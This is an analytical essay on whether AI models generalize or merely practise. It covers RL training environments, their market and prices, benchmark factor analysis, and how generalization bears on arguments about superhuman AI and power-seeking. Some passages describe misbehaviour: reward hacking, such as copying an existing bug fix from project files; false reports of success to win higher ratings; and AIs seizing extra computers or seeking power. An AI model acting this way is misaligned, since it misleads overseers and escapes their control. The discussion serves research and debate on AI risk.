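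Whether such a model learns efficiently depends on which experience we count. Ngo counted only practice at the task itself, and by that measure Astra learns these games better than most people do. Chollet also counts earlier experience, to the extent that it is relevant. By his measure, it is unclear whether Astra learns more efficiently than people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its training resembled the games, and people also bring years of relevant experience.

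Ngo's measure is more useful for predicting which jobs AI will do, because a developer pays for pretraining only once. Chollet's is a better guide to how a model will handle a job that has little in common with anything in its training data.

### Can models learn on the job?

Ngo's definition of generalization allows an AI weeks or months of experience in a new job. An AI can benefit from that experience only if it retains what it learns, and most language models are poor at this. As far as is publicly known, the leading models' weights stay fixed while they work for a customer, so an office uses the same weights in June as in January unless the developer has released a new model.

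Developers make up for this with memory outside the weights. A model can keep a long record of its work in its input, summarize that record when it gets too long, or write notes to a file and read them the next day. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, better memory alone roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier delivers late, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No set of instructions would be enough, because people learn an instrument by adjusting as they play. Epoch's house style may be a small example of such a skill, since even a good collection of sample charts did not teach it to Fable 5.1.

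Another option is to keep training the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and fine-tune on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers later. The model's accuracy on questions about a passage it could no longer see rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it trained on more passages in a row, it answered questions about the earlier ones less accurately, because new training changes weights that old skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since the 1980s.

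Some products already learn from use in a more limited way. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, described in 2025 how it updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company rewards the model when a user accepts a suggestion, and can train and release a new version within about two hours. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company can do this because it handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and quickly learns whether users accept the suggestions.

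That is learning after deployment, but it pools many users' experience of one narrow task, much as Drexler's AI services would. A new executive can learn only from one company's decisions.

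## What is driving recent gains?

Since about 2024, developers of leading models have followed broad pretraining with reinforcement learning on a very large number of specific tasks. They began with mathematics and programming problems, and have since added office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. AI has improved quickly since then, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from generalization and how much from direct practice.

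### How do developers train a leading model?

The process has four steps, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese article on the trade in training data:

1. Developers pretrain the model on public web pages, books and code. They have already used most of the good public text.
2. In mid-training, it continues on a smaller, cleaner collection of code, mathematics and academic writing.
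3. They fine-tune it on examples that experts have written.
4. They use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks in simulated settings.

Developers call these simulated settings RL environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. They explain that an environment determines which actions the model can take, such as clicking buttons or running code, and what each action does. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program that checks the result or a second language model that marks it against a list of criteria.

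For example, the environment might be a copy of Excel, and the task might be to turn raw sales records into a table of revenue by region. The model makes 64 attempts, and the grader compares each table with the correct one. If 16 attempts succeed, training makes the steps in those 16 more likely and the steps in the other 48 less likely. The same copy of Excel can support hundreds of other tasks.

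Since a model learns nothing from tasks it never solves, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model could solve at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 6% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time. Developers need tasks of varying difficulty, because practice on easier tasks can help the model solve harder ones. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

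This pipeline has features of both of Ngo's routes. Developers optimize the model for every task on their list, as they would on the task-based route. But all the training changes a single set of weights, which already contain what the model learned in pretraining, and customers then use the model for work that was never on the list. For example, if the model has practised thousands of spreadsheet tasks, its skill with spreadsheets is task-based, but it is generalizing if it can also use an accounting program it has never seen.

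### Who makes the practice tasks?

The labs build some environments themselves and buy others. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI and chip industries, counted more than 35 new companies selling them. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI, which used to supply mainly examples and ratings written by people, now sell environments too. The prices below come mostly from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026:

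| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One exceptionally complex programming task | $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the usual price |

OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis. At $20,000 each, every hundred would have cost $2 million.

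In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The leading labs don't publish how many tasks they train on, but task prices allow a rough estimate. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or fewer if the lab also paid for new environments or exclusive rights.

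Most other spending figures cover a wider range of training data. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts who did the work. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Neither figure shows how much was spent on environments.

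The work is also spreading to more professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters who offer lawyers that rate to teach and grade AI. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor had earlier bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

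Computing still costs far more than practice tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of a single task. One training run costs $480 per task if a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. Reusing the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400, so a lab that buys a bad task for $200 could waste 12 times as much on computing. Mechanize sells RL tasks and has an interest in persuading labs to pay for better ones, but the arithmetic is reasonable.

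Making good tasks in large numbers is difficult. A model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might search the project's files for a later version that already contains the fix. Suppliers may also commit fraud. Z Finance describes a Chinese data-labelling order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several subcontractors, until the price was only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding.

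Large purchases of environments don't prove that environments caused most of the recent progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has argued that better environments probably won't speed up progress beyond the existing trend, because the same effort would otherwise have gone into something nearly as useful.

### Do labs need all this practice because models generalize badly?

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by Dwarkesh Patel, describes labs paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use at work. Patel argued that there was little point in building these skills in beforehand if models would soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

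Patel illustrated the problem with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel agreed that it could be done, but thought the researcher had missed the point, because another laboratory might prepare its slides differently and the biologist would have some other small task the next day. Employers value people partly because they can learn such things without a new training program for each one.

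Patel agreed that it's more efficient to teach a model to use common tools, such as browsers, once than to have every copy learn separately, but he thought people underestimated how much of a job depends on the particular company.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a list of 18,797 tasks in 923 American occupations. As a rough estimate, if each task needed 1,000 practice problems at $1,000 apiece, the problems would cost about $19 billion in total, roughly what OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026. Training an AI on every standard task might therefore be affordable even if training on one task didn't improve its performance on others, but training it on every company's version of every task would not be.

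Patel's dilemma leaves out other possibilities, though. A model could be fairly good at learning on the job and still benefit from practice beforehand, as medical students do. The labs also compete for customers now, so they have good reason to buy spreadsheet tasks even if they expect to find a better learning method in two years. Their purchases are stronger evidence that current models need the practice than of what the labs expect from future models.

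Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thought poor generalization was the main problem. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he tried to explain why models did so well on difficult tests but had so little economic effect. For example, a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

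Sutskever's explanation was that developers often choose what a model practises in reinforcement learning by taking inspiration from the tests they want it to pass. He thought this practice improves the test scores much more than it improves other work, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. A model is like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competitive programming problem they can find and then generate more.

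Sutskever also considered whether evolution explains why people learn from so little data. It might explain this for seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning, and that AI researchers could find one too.

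A year later, Sutskever's comparison with people looks too broad, given how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3. His account still fits Epoch AI's office tasks well, because benchmark scores did not predict useful work well on those tasks.

### Could enough practice tasks produce generalization?

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agreed that reinforcement learning was producing brittle skills, but thought this was because the labs had used too few kinds of task. Training on varied text had let GPT-3 do many tasks without fine-tuning for each. They expected reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments to similarly produce models that adapt quickly to tasks they have never practised.

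One estimate of how far reinforcement learning still had to go was based on how long a person would need to do a model's practice tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. By comparison, people would need tens of thousands of years to write as much text as GPT-3 trained on.

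By one estimate, using as much computing on reinforcement learning as the leading labs used on pretraining would take about 10,000 years of practice. This would require multiplying DeepSeek-R1's computing by about 1,000, which would turn its six years of practice into 6,000. The figure was rounded up to about 10,000 because the estimate was so uncertain.

If each task takes a person eight hours, 10,000 years is about 11 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost $2 billion to $22 billion, and day-long tasks are probably at the expensive end. Anthropic's reported $1 billion would not be enough, but several years of spending by the largest labs could be.

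Barnett and colleagues proposed a cheaper source of practice, which they called replication training. A model gets a detailed description of an existing program and has to write another that behaves exactly the same way. Grading is easy because a computer can give both programs the same inputs and compare the outputs. There is plenty of software to copy, from small encryption tools to websites and games. The work requires a model to read instructions carefully, notice its own mistakes and keep going for a long time.

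Replication training would supply the amount of practice that the comparison with GPT-3 suggests is needed, but probably not the variety. GPT-3's training text covered cooking, law, romance and almost everything else people write about, while 10,000 years of copying software would all be practice at programming. According to the essay, replication training probably wouldn't make models good at high-level management.

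The comparison also holds only if GPT-3 really generalized. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that pretraining might not generalize especially well and might simply include practice at almost everything. If so, reinforcement learning would need to cover almost everything too. A model trained in thousands of environments would look very general for the same reason that GPT-3 did, but would still struggle with any job unlike all of them.

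The results of transfer experiments fall between these views, but nobody has published an experiment near the scale Barnett and colleagues had in mind, with thousands of very different environments and a careful test on work outside them.

### Patel's change of mind

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to advance much faster than he had earlier that year, when he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AIs would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

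However, Patel had not concluded that models now generalize well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it could solve a famous mathematical problem but couldn't do his video editor's job. He also thought it was far better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

Patel had changed his view of AI research. Less than a year earlier, he had found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give that ability to other AIs. He came to think that AIs could become very good at AI research through practice, as they did at mathematics, because it has measurable goals, such as reducing a model's error at predicting text. They could then discover better ways to train AI, and their successors would be more general.

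In support of his new view, Patel pointed out that advances in AI tend to spread from one task to others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. Developers first used reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, and now use them in many fields.

These examples show that a training *method* can work in many fields, as AlphaZero's did in three games. That is different from a trained model applying its skills to new work. Patel's argument requires today's models to find a method that produces models that can generalize, but it doesn't require today's models to generalize themselves.

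Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that researchers must first define a measure of progress that a model can't cheat. She thought most of the difficulty of building AGI was in turning vague goals into something measurable. Patel suggested several measures, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also cited a study he helped carry out, which found that pretraining data had improved since 2019 mainly through better filtering and better artificial text. Machine learning researchers can make both improvements without being experts in anything else. Patel's answer is more convincing for pretraining than for practice tasks, since the labs still pay lawyers to write and grade legal work.

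Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay on a GPT-3 moment and now works at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

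Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how far AIs could improve themselves with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be confident that AIs could get very far this way. Kokotajlo expected weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AIs had automated AI research.

The source of recent gains matters to this disagreement. If the gains came mostly from new practice tasks, even brilliant AI researchers might have to wait for people and companies to supply more. If they came instead from better training methods that let models learn more from the same tasks, a fixed supply of data would be much less of an obstacle.

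### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed the scores of dozens of publicly available language models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for roughly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors accounted for about 97%. Epoch AI also found one dominant factor when it analysed newer models in 2025. This factor could be a general ability that carries over from one task to another.

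A small invented example shows what such an analysis does. Suppose four models take three tests, with these scores in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 27 | 42 | −3 |
| B | 38 | 39 | 58 | −1 |
| C | 58 | 61 | 68 | 1 |
| D | 82 | 73 | 72 | 3 |

The last column gives each model a single number, *f*, from which we can estimate all three of its scores:

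- mathematics = 50 + 10*f*
- programming = 50 + 8*f*
- law = 60 + 5*f*

For model D, the formulas give 80, 74 and 75, close to its real scores of 82, 73 and 72. To measure how well the formulas work overall, we square each score's distance from the average for its test and add up the squares, which gives 3,852. The squared distances between the real scores and the estimates add up to only 72. The single factor therefore accounts for 1 − 72/3,852, or about 98%, of the variation.

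Now suppose that A, B, C and D are successive models from one company, and that nothing transfers between the three subjects. For each new model, the company buys enough practice to add about 20 points in mathematics, 16 in programming and 10 in law. This produces the same table, even though the models have no general ability. The factor would then measure how much practice the company had bought by each model's release.

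Psychologists have had the same problem explaining human abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who were good at one school subject tended to be good at others, and proposed that the subjects drew on a shared general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many separate small abilities would produce the same pattern if each test drew on a lot of them.

For AI, the factor is even harder to interpret because developers try to improve everything at once. A newer model usually has more pretraining, more computing power and more practice tasks of every kind. Some of those tasks closely resemble the tests. According to Z Finance, Chinese data companies sell practice sets drawn from the same sources as popular benchmarks and reword the questions for model developers. If a developer buys such sets for ten benchmarks, its scores on all ten will rise together.

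Ruan's analysis also covered mainly models that had only been through pretraining, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's newer data is more relevant, and it contained a second, smaller factor. Models that scored high on this factor were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and understanding images. Anthropic's Claude models stood out so much that Epoch called the factor "Claudiness". This factor suggests that what a developer emphasizes affects a model's strengths, although the dominant factor affects them more.

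Removing the general upward trend first would be more informative. In the example, model D scored 2 points above the trend in mathematics and 3 points below it in law. The scores of models A to C also differed from the trend in opposite directions on the two tests. If real models showed this pattern, practice at mathematics might be holding back performance in law. If models with unusually good mathematics for their release date were also unusually good at law, that would be some evidence of transfer, unless their developers had simply given them more practice in both.

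### How could we tell practice from generalization?

The clearest sign of generalization would be improvement in fields nobody had built environments for. In the invented example, suppose a fifth model gets more practice in mathematics and programming but none in law, and scores 90 in mathematics and 82 in programming. Its law score should rise to about 80 if one general ability lies behind all three scores, but stay near 72 if each subject depends on a separate ability.

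SemiAnalysis gives one possible real case of generalization. OpenAI's o3 became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it for this. It had learned to zoom in on images and reason about them, and it could combine this with its knowledge of places. The new skill is useful, but it builds on abilities o3 already had, and one example can't show how often this happens.

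In Mercor's map of benchmarks, only 208 of the 923 occupations include a task with at least five benchmark questions, and coverage is especially thin in health care and education. Developers have had less reason to train models for work that no public test measures. But a lab may have private training environments for nursing or teaching, so outsiders can't assume that models haven't been trained for these fields.

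Labs could settle much of this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, except that one copy gets no accounting, and then testing both on accounting. They could repeat the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 other kinds of work in the training. If varied practice produces generalization, the gap between the two copies should shrink as the number of other kinds of work grows. If the gap stays the same, the extra tasks have added skills without making the model better at new ones. It would also help to know how many accounting tasks the copy trained without accounting needs to catch up.

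Outsiders could use video games as a test. Erdil predicted that by 2027 AIs would be able to beat any game on Steam, an online shop with tens of thousands of games. A lab could train a model on a large share of the existing games, so the fairest test would use games released after training ended.

Labs' purchases are weaker evidence, but easier to observe. If models could learn unfamiliar software from a few hours of use, labs should eventually stop paying for copies of ordinary business applications. Mercor is planning for continued demand. It expects that by 2028 it will earn more from AI start-ups and large companies than from foundation model developers, and Foody argues that models need to learn how each company works. Mercor would lose business if he were wrong, but its customers' spending will show whether they agree with him.

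## Does the premise of superhuman AI need this claim?

The second species argument begins with the premise that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. This premise could come true in two forms:

- In the *collective form*, AI systems taken together outperform humanity at nearly everything.
- In the *single-system form*, one AI, or a group of its copies, outperforms humanity at nearly everything.

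Suppose one AI designs better drugs than any laboratory, another plans better military campaigns than any general, and thousands of others each lead their own field. If none of them could do another's job, the collective form would be true but the single-system form would be false.

For both forms, it matters whether AIs ever learn to generalize well, not which route reaches superhuman general AI first. Even if the task-based route got there ten years earlier, AIs that generalize well could still arrive later. The table therefore compares two worlds, one where broad training eventually lets AIs do well at jobs they have hardly practised, and one where it never does.

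| | AIs eventually generalize well | AIs never generalize well |
|---|---|---|
| Collective form | True if general AIs, alone or alongside specialized ones, far exceed people | True only if developers can find enough practice for nearly every job |
| Single-system form | True if developers can take a general AI far beyond human level | True only if one system can practise nearly every job |

A single system could therefore be superhuman without generalizing well. DeepMind's Gato learned 604 tasks with one set of weights. If developers had enough practice data for every job, they could in principle train one network on all of it. But that network would do badly at any new kind of job until someone collected data for it.

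### Superhuman AI without a superhuman system

The collective form is close to what Drexler predicted in 2019. He expected AI services to become "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning they would get ever closer to covering every human task. If they came to cover half of the remaining tasks each year, they would cover about 97% after five years and 99.9% after ten. The collective form requires only "nearly everything", so it could come true while people were still better at a few things.

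Drexler thought powerful self-modifying agents would become easier to build, but probably in a world whose AI services had already reached a superintelligent level. There would then be much less reason to build them. On this view, the collective form of the premise comes true first and doesn't depend on the single-system form.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the related comment that AI might be far ahead of people in most fields before any one system can do everything. Suppose there are 100 fields, and by some date AI has a 95% chance of having overtaken people in each one, independently of the others. On average, AI would lead in 95 fields, but the chance of it leading in all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chance that a single system led in all of them would be lower still. This calculation exaggerates the difference because real fields aren't independent, since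 a better general model can improve many at once, but leading in every field is still much harder than leading in most.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that developers could probably train a narrow AI to beat people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task, because they could devise a way to score its performance. If he is right, the collective form needs little generalization for jobs that break down into such tasks. The job of chief executive, Ngo's example, may not break down this way.

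Separate systems might also do things together that none could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google, describes a scenario in which AGI emerges from interactions between agents that individually fall short of it. They could form a "group agent", much as people form a corporation. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can build an airliner even though none of its employees could build one alone.

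The comparison with a corporation supports the task-based route less than it might seem, because every employee is a general intelligence. When a supplier goes bankrupt, the engineers and accountants can work out what it means for their jobs. A group of narrow AIs would need either practice at such problems or a member with enough general understanding to handle them.

So if AIs never generalize well, the collective form could still be true except in jobs where practice is too scarce. How much that exception matters depends on which jobs it includes. AI would still have outperformed humanity by any reasonable standard if people stayed ahead only at judging wine. But if they stayed ahead at political and business strategy, they might still be able to steer the future, which is what the second species argument is about. Strategy is also one of the areas with the least practice data, which is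 a problem for the collective form.

### From human level to superintelligence

Ngo's argument for the single-system form starts with AGI, and Ngo's definition of AGI already includes generalization. Once a human-level AGI exists, Ngo gives three reasons why one like it could surpass people:

- **Speed.** Transistors pass signals about four million times as fast as neurons. If thinking sped up by the same factor, an AGI could do more than seven years of thinking in a minute.
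- **Size.** A neural network could be several orders of magnitude larger than a human brain.
- **Design.** Evolution has had little time to select for skills such as mathematics, so there should be easy improvements to make.

The speed figure is far too high as a forecast, because a large network performs an enormous number of operations for each word it writes. Aguirre suggests that a superintelligence could run hundreds of times faster than people. At 300 times human speed, a year of human thinking would take about 29 hours, still a huge advantage.

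Speed and size would not make a narrow system general. A Go program that ran four million times faster would still only play Go. Extra speed would let it practise more, but only on tasks that a computer can simulate.

Ngo points out that copying a current AI also doesn't widen the range of tasks it can do, though it lets people apply the AI to more work. A thousand copies of a translation system could translate a thousand books at once, but they couldn't negotiate the publishing rights.

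Copies of an AGI could do more by dividing a difficult problem among themselves. Ngo therefore expected superintelligence to arrive as a large group of AGIs, which he called a collective AGI. Despite the name, it belongs to the single-system form if its members are copies of one system. The members could also learn from one another and pass on their discoveries, as people have done throughout history.

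This step from human level to superintelligence depends heavily on generalization. One copy has to work out how to divide a problem that nobody has divided before, and the others have to do parts that nobody trained them to do. A narrow AI could receive another system's discoveries but could use only those relevant to its own task.

The two forms are not always clearly distinct. Ngo notes that a single AGI might consist of many intelligent modules, and a company could sell a thousand separate services as one assistant. The argument depends on whether the whole system can take on unfamiliar work.

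### Does automated AI research remove the dependence?

Ngo also expected AIs to improve the training of their successors. He compared an AI editing its own weights to a person trying to become more intelligent through brain surgery, and thought it more likely that an AI would change the design or training process and then train a new model. This is largely what human researchers do now.

AI research might not require a general AI. Drexler argued that any mechanism an agent could use to improve itself would first speed up ordinary research and development, where the mechanism could work without the agent. Patel's forecast also starts with narrow AIs that are very good at AI research.

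In that forecast, though, the AIs' successors do generalize well, and they would have to before speed, copying and further research could take them beyond human level. The single-system form therefore still depends on generalization, though automated research could let AIs, rather than people, work out how to achieve it. The human brain suggests that a better learning method exists, but it doesn't show that AIs with poor generalization could find it.

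Nor would fast AI researchers necessarily make research equally fast. An AI no more intelligent than a human theorist but 100 times faster could do a century of pure thinking in a year. But suppose a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

times faster. With *k* = 100, a project that is 40% waiting speeds up by a factor of about 2.5, and one that is 10% waiting by a factor of about 9. Ngo made a similar point about retraining, which a shortage of computing power could delay even if an AI designed improvements very quickly.

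The collective form would benefit more directly, because automated research would make every new service cheaper to develop. But automated research alone wouldn't provide practice at long-term strategy.

### Would a collection of services have goals?

The form superhuman AI takes affects the rest of the second species argument. Premise 2 is that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. One system with such goals is fairly easy to imagine, but it is much less clear what it would mean for thousands of separate services to have them.

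Drexler argued that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent maximizing a utility function, which is a score for how good each outcome is. This can be true even if every service is perfectly rational. Suppose three services vote on which of three power stations to build:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
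| Reliability | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function could describe the group's preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

A group without consistent goals can still be dangerous. Ngo's example is humanity, which took over the world without a unified plan because many individuals tried to expand their own influence over a short period. Competing AI services could push people aside in a similar way. Drexler also warned that services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he wanted more research on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

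In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argued that a group could have the traits of an agent even if its members did not. How the members trained is an important factor. If they mainly practised cooperating, the group would be more likely to act as a single agent. If they competed, the group would be less unified, but each member might have learned to seek influence over the others. If they never trained together, their ability to cooperate would depend on how well their existing skills generalized.

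Copies of one AI would probably share most of their goals, so researchers could learn a lot about the group by studying the original. A group of specialists would be harder to understand this way, because the group might be much more agentic than any of its members. But specialization could also make it safer to use some of them separately. For example, people could use a service that drafts plans without connecting it to the services that carry them out.

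So a group of general AIs copied from one original fits premise 2 more naturally than a collection of narrow services does, though either kind of group could have large-scale goals or lack them.

### Do goals generalize along with skills?

Developers are unlikely to train AIs on tasks that last for decades or affect the whole world. If AIs end up with goals on that scale, the goals will probably have grown out of smaller ones. Ngo thought this was likely, because it happened to people. Evolution never selected significantly for caring about the distant future, yet some people spend their lives trying to influence it. Similarly, an AI rewarded for collecting resources in a simulation might acquire the goal of collecting as many as possible anywhere.

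Developers also have a reason to encourage long-term motivation. An AI chief executive would need it, as well as skill, to choose between actions based on their effects over years or decades.

But goals don't have to grow this way. Ngo explained to a reader that someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to be slightly surer of getting one, but most people don't think about coffee like that. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table would give up if doing so required world peace. Their goals apply only within an ordinary context, and an AI's goals might be limited in the same way.

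An AI could also have very general skills but few goals, if any. Ngo cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find most difficult are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Scientific research might therefore be easier to automate than human-like goals and desires. Ngo also thought that agency has to be selected for during training and doesn't simply emerge from intelligence. The claim that skills generalize therefore supports premise 2 but can't establish it.

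### Why is generalization hard to check?

If people use an AI only for tasks like those it practised, developers can test it on many new examples. Suppose it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests in a row. An AI with a failure rate of 0.1% would do this only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000), so the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But this calculation applies only to tasks like those tested, and an AI that generalizes is valuable largely because people can use it for other tasks.

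Aguirre draws a similar contrast between narrow and general systems. Nobody can predict a top chess program's moves, but it only plays chess. With a general system, people also can't reliably predict which subjects it will be able to handle or what kinds of things it will do. GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text, but it gained many abilities they hadn't predicted or intended. Narrow systems can also fail unexpectedly, as when a self-driving car meets an unusual road, but the range of things they might do is much smaller.

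An AI's goals are even harder to check than its skills, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in every test. Ngo gave the example of an AI that earns a reward for each mathematics problem it solves. During training, it can only think about the problems and has no way to get more computers. It might learn the goal of solving problems by thinking, or the goal of solving them by any available means. Both goals would lead to the same scores until the AI had a chance to take over more computers.

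### What did Ngo and Christiano disagree about?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, described how AI could lead to catastrophe. In the first half of his story, AIs become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime instead of actual crime, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over the future.

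In early 2021, Ngo criticized this half as a story about narrow AI. He asked how anyone could train a narrow system on whether extortion would lead to an arrest several months later. An AI that could plan that far ahead in the real world would need reasoning roughly as general as a person's. But developers could then teach it vaguer, more desirable goals, and it could learn them as people do, who can follow vague instructions after very few examples.

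Christiano replied that he hadn't intended any distinction between narrow and general AI. The AIs in his story understood the world in detail, but people chose them by trial and error, judging their results without understanding how they worked. Ngo later removed the criticism from one version of the essay.

Once they had cleared this up, they disagreed mainly about which goals AIs would carry over from short tasks to long ones. Ngo argued that a task changes when it gets longer. For example, reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years, so an AI would be unlikely to learn a long-term goal of reducing reported crime from short practice tasks. It would more likely learn a general motivation to follow instructions, because that would be useful across many kinds of training.

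Christiano thought an AI could learn to do whatever the person instructing it would rate highly just as naturally as it could learn to follow the instructions. The two motivations lead to the same behaviour until the AI can make its work look better than it is. If a project fails, an honest report follows the instructions, but a false report of success might get a higher rating.

They also disagreed about how much long-term practice AIs would get. Ngo distinguished feedback that was easy enough to collect for use in training from the much more laborious checks people could make after an AI was in use. Whole academic disciplines might spend years studying the most powerful AIs, and an AI that had never trained on such checks would have had little chance to learn to fool them.

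Christiano expected a smaller difference between the two. He thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic. He pointed out that a training method that worked for tasks from one second to one month long would already cover a factor of about 2.6 million in duration, and that going from one month to two years is only another factor of 24.

This also challenges Ngo's argument about scarce data. The roughly 3,600 chief executive tenures at 500 large companies over 50 years cover 25,000 company-years, each of which could supply a one-year plan. If a year's results are informative enough, direct practice could teach more of the job than Ngo expected. But many strategies take longer than a year to judge, so an AI would still have to generalize from short plans to long ones.

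Christiano thought that if people really tried, the chance of "some nice generalization", such as friendliness, was at least 25% to 50% and at most 50% to 75%. He worried that developers might be unable to tell whether they had succeeded, because AIs with bad motivations could also behave well over long periods.

### Must a dangerous AI be general?

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines dangerous capability by the tasks an AI can perform. The AI must beat the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and business strategy. Carlsmith also requires that the AI make and carry out plans, and that it understand the world well enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would involve.

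By this definition, it doesn't matter whether an AI learned these skills through direct practice or by generalizing. An AI that had practised hacking and persuasion for the equivalent of centuries could meet Carlsmith's conditions even if it couldn't keep accounts or write a decent poem. It would need broad knowledge of people and institutions, but a system can have such knowledge and still be good at only a few tasks.

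Aguirre gives generality a much larger role because he thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, a chatbot may be general but leave all the decisions to its user, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre wants developers to keep building tools that lack at least one of the three properties. He proposes strict legal liability for harm from systems with all three, and protection from that liability for more limited ones.

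Carlsmith's definition seems better for recognizing danger, since an autonomous hacking system could do enormous damage without being general. Aguirre's definition helps explain why a general system would be harder to contain. If people block one of its plans, it may be able to try something in a different field, whereas a system that can only hack has fewer alternatives.

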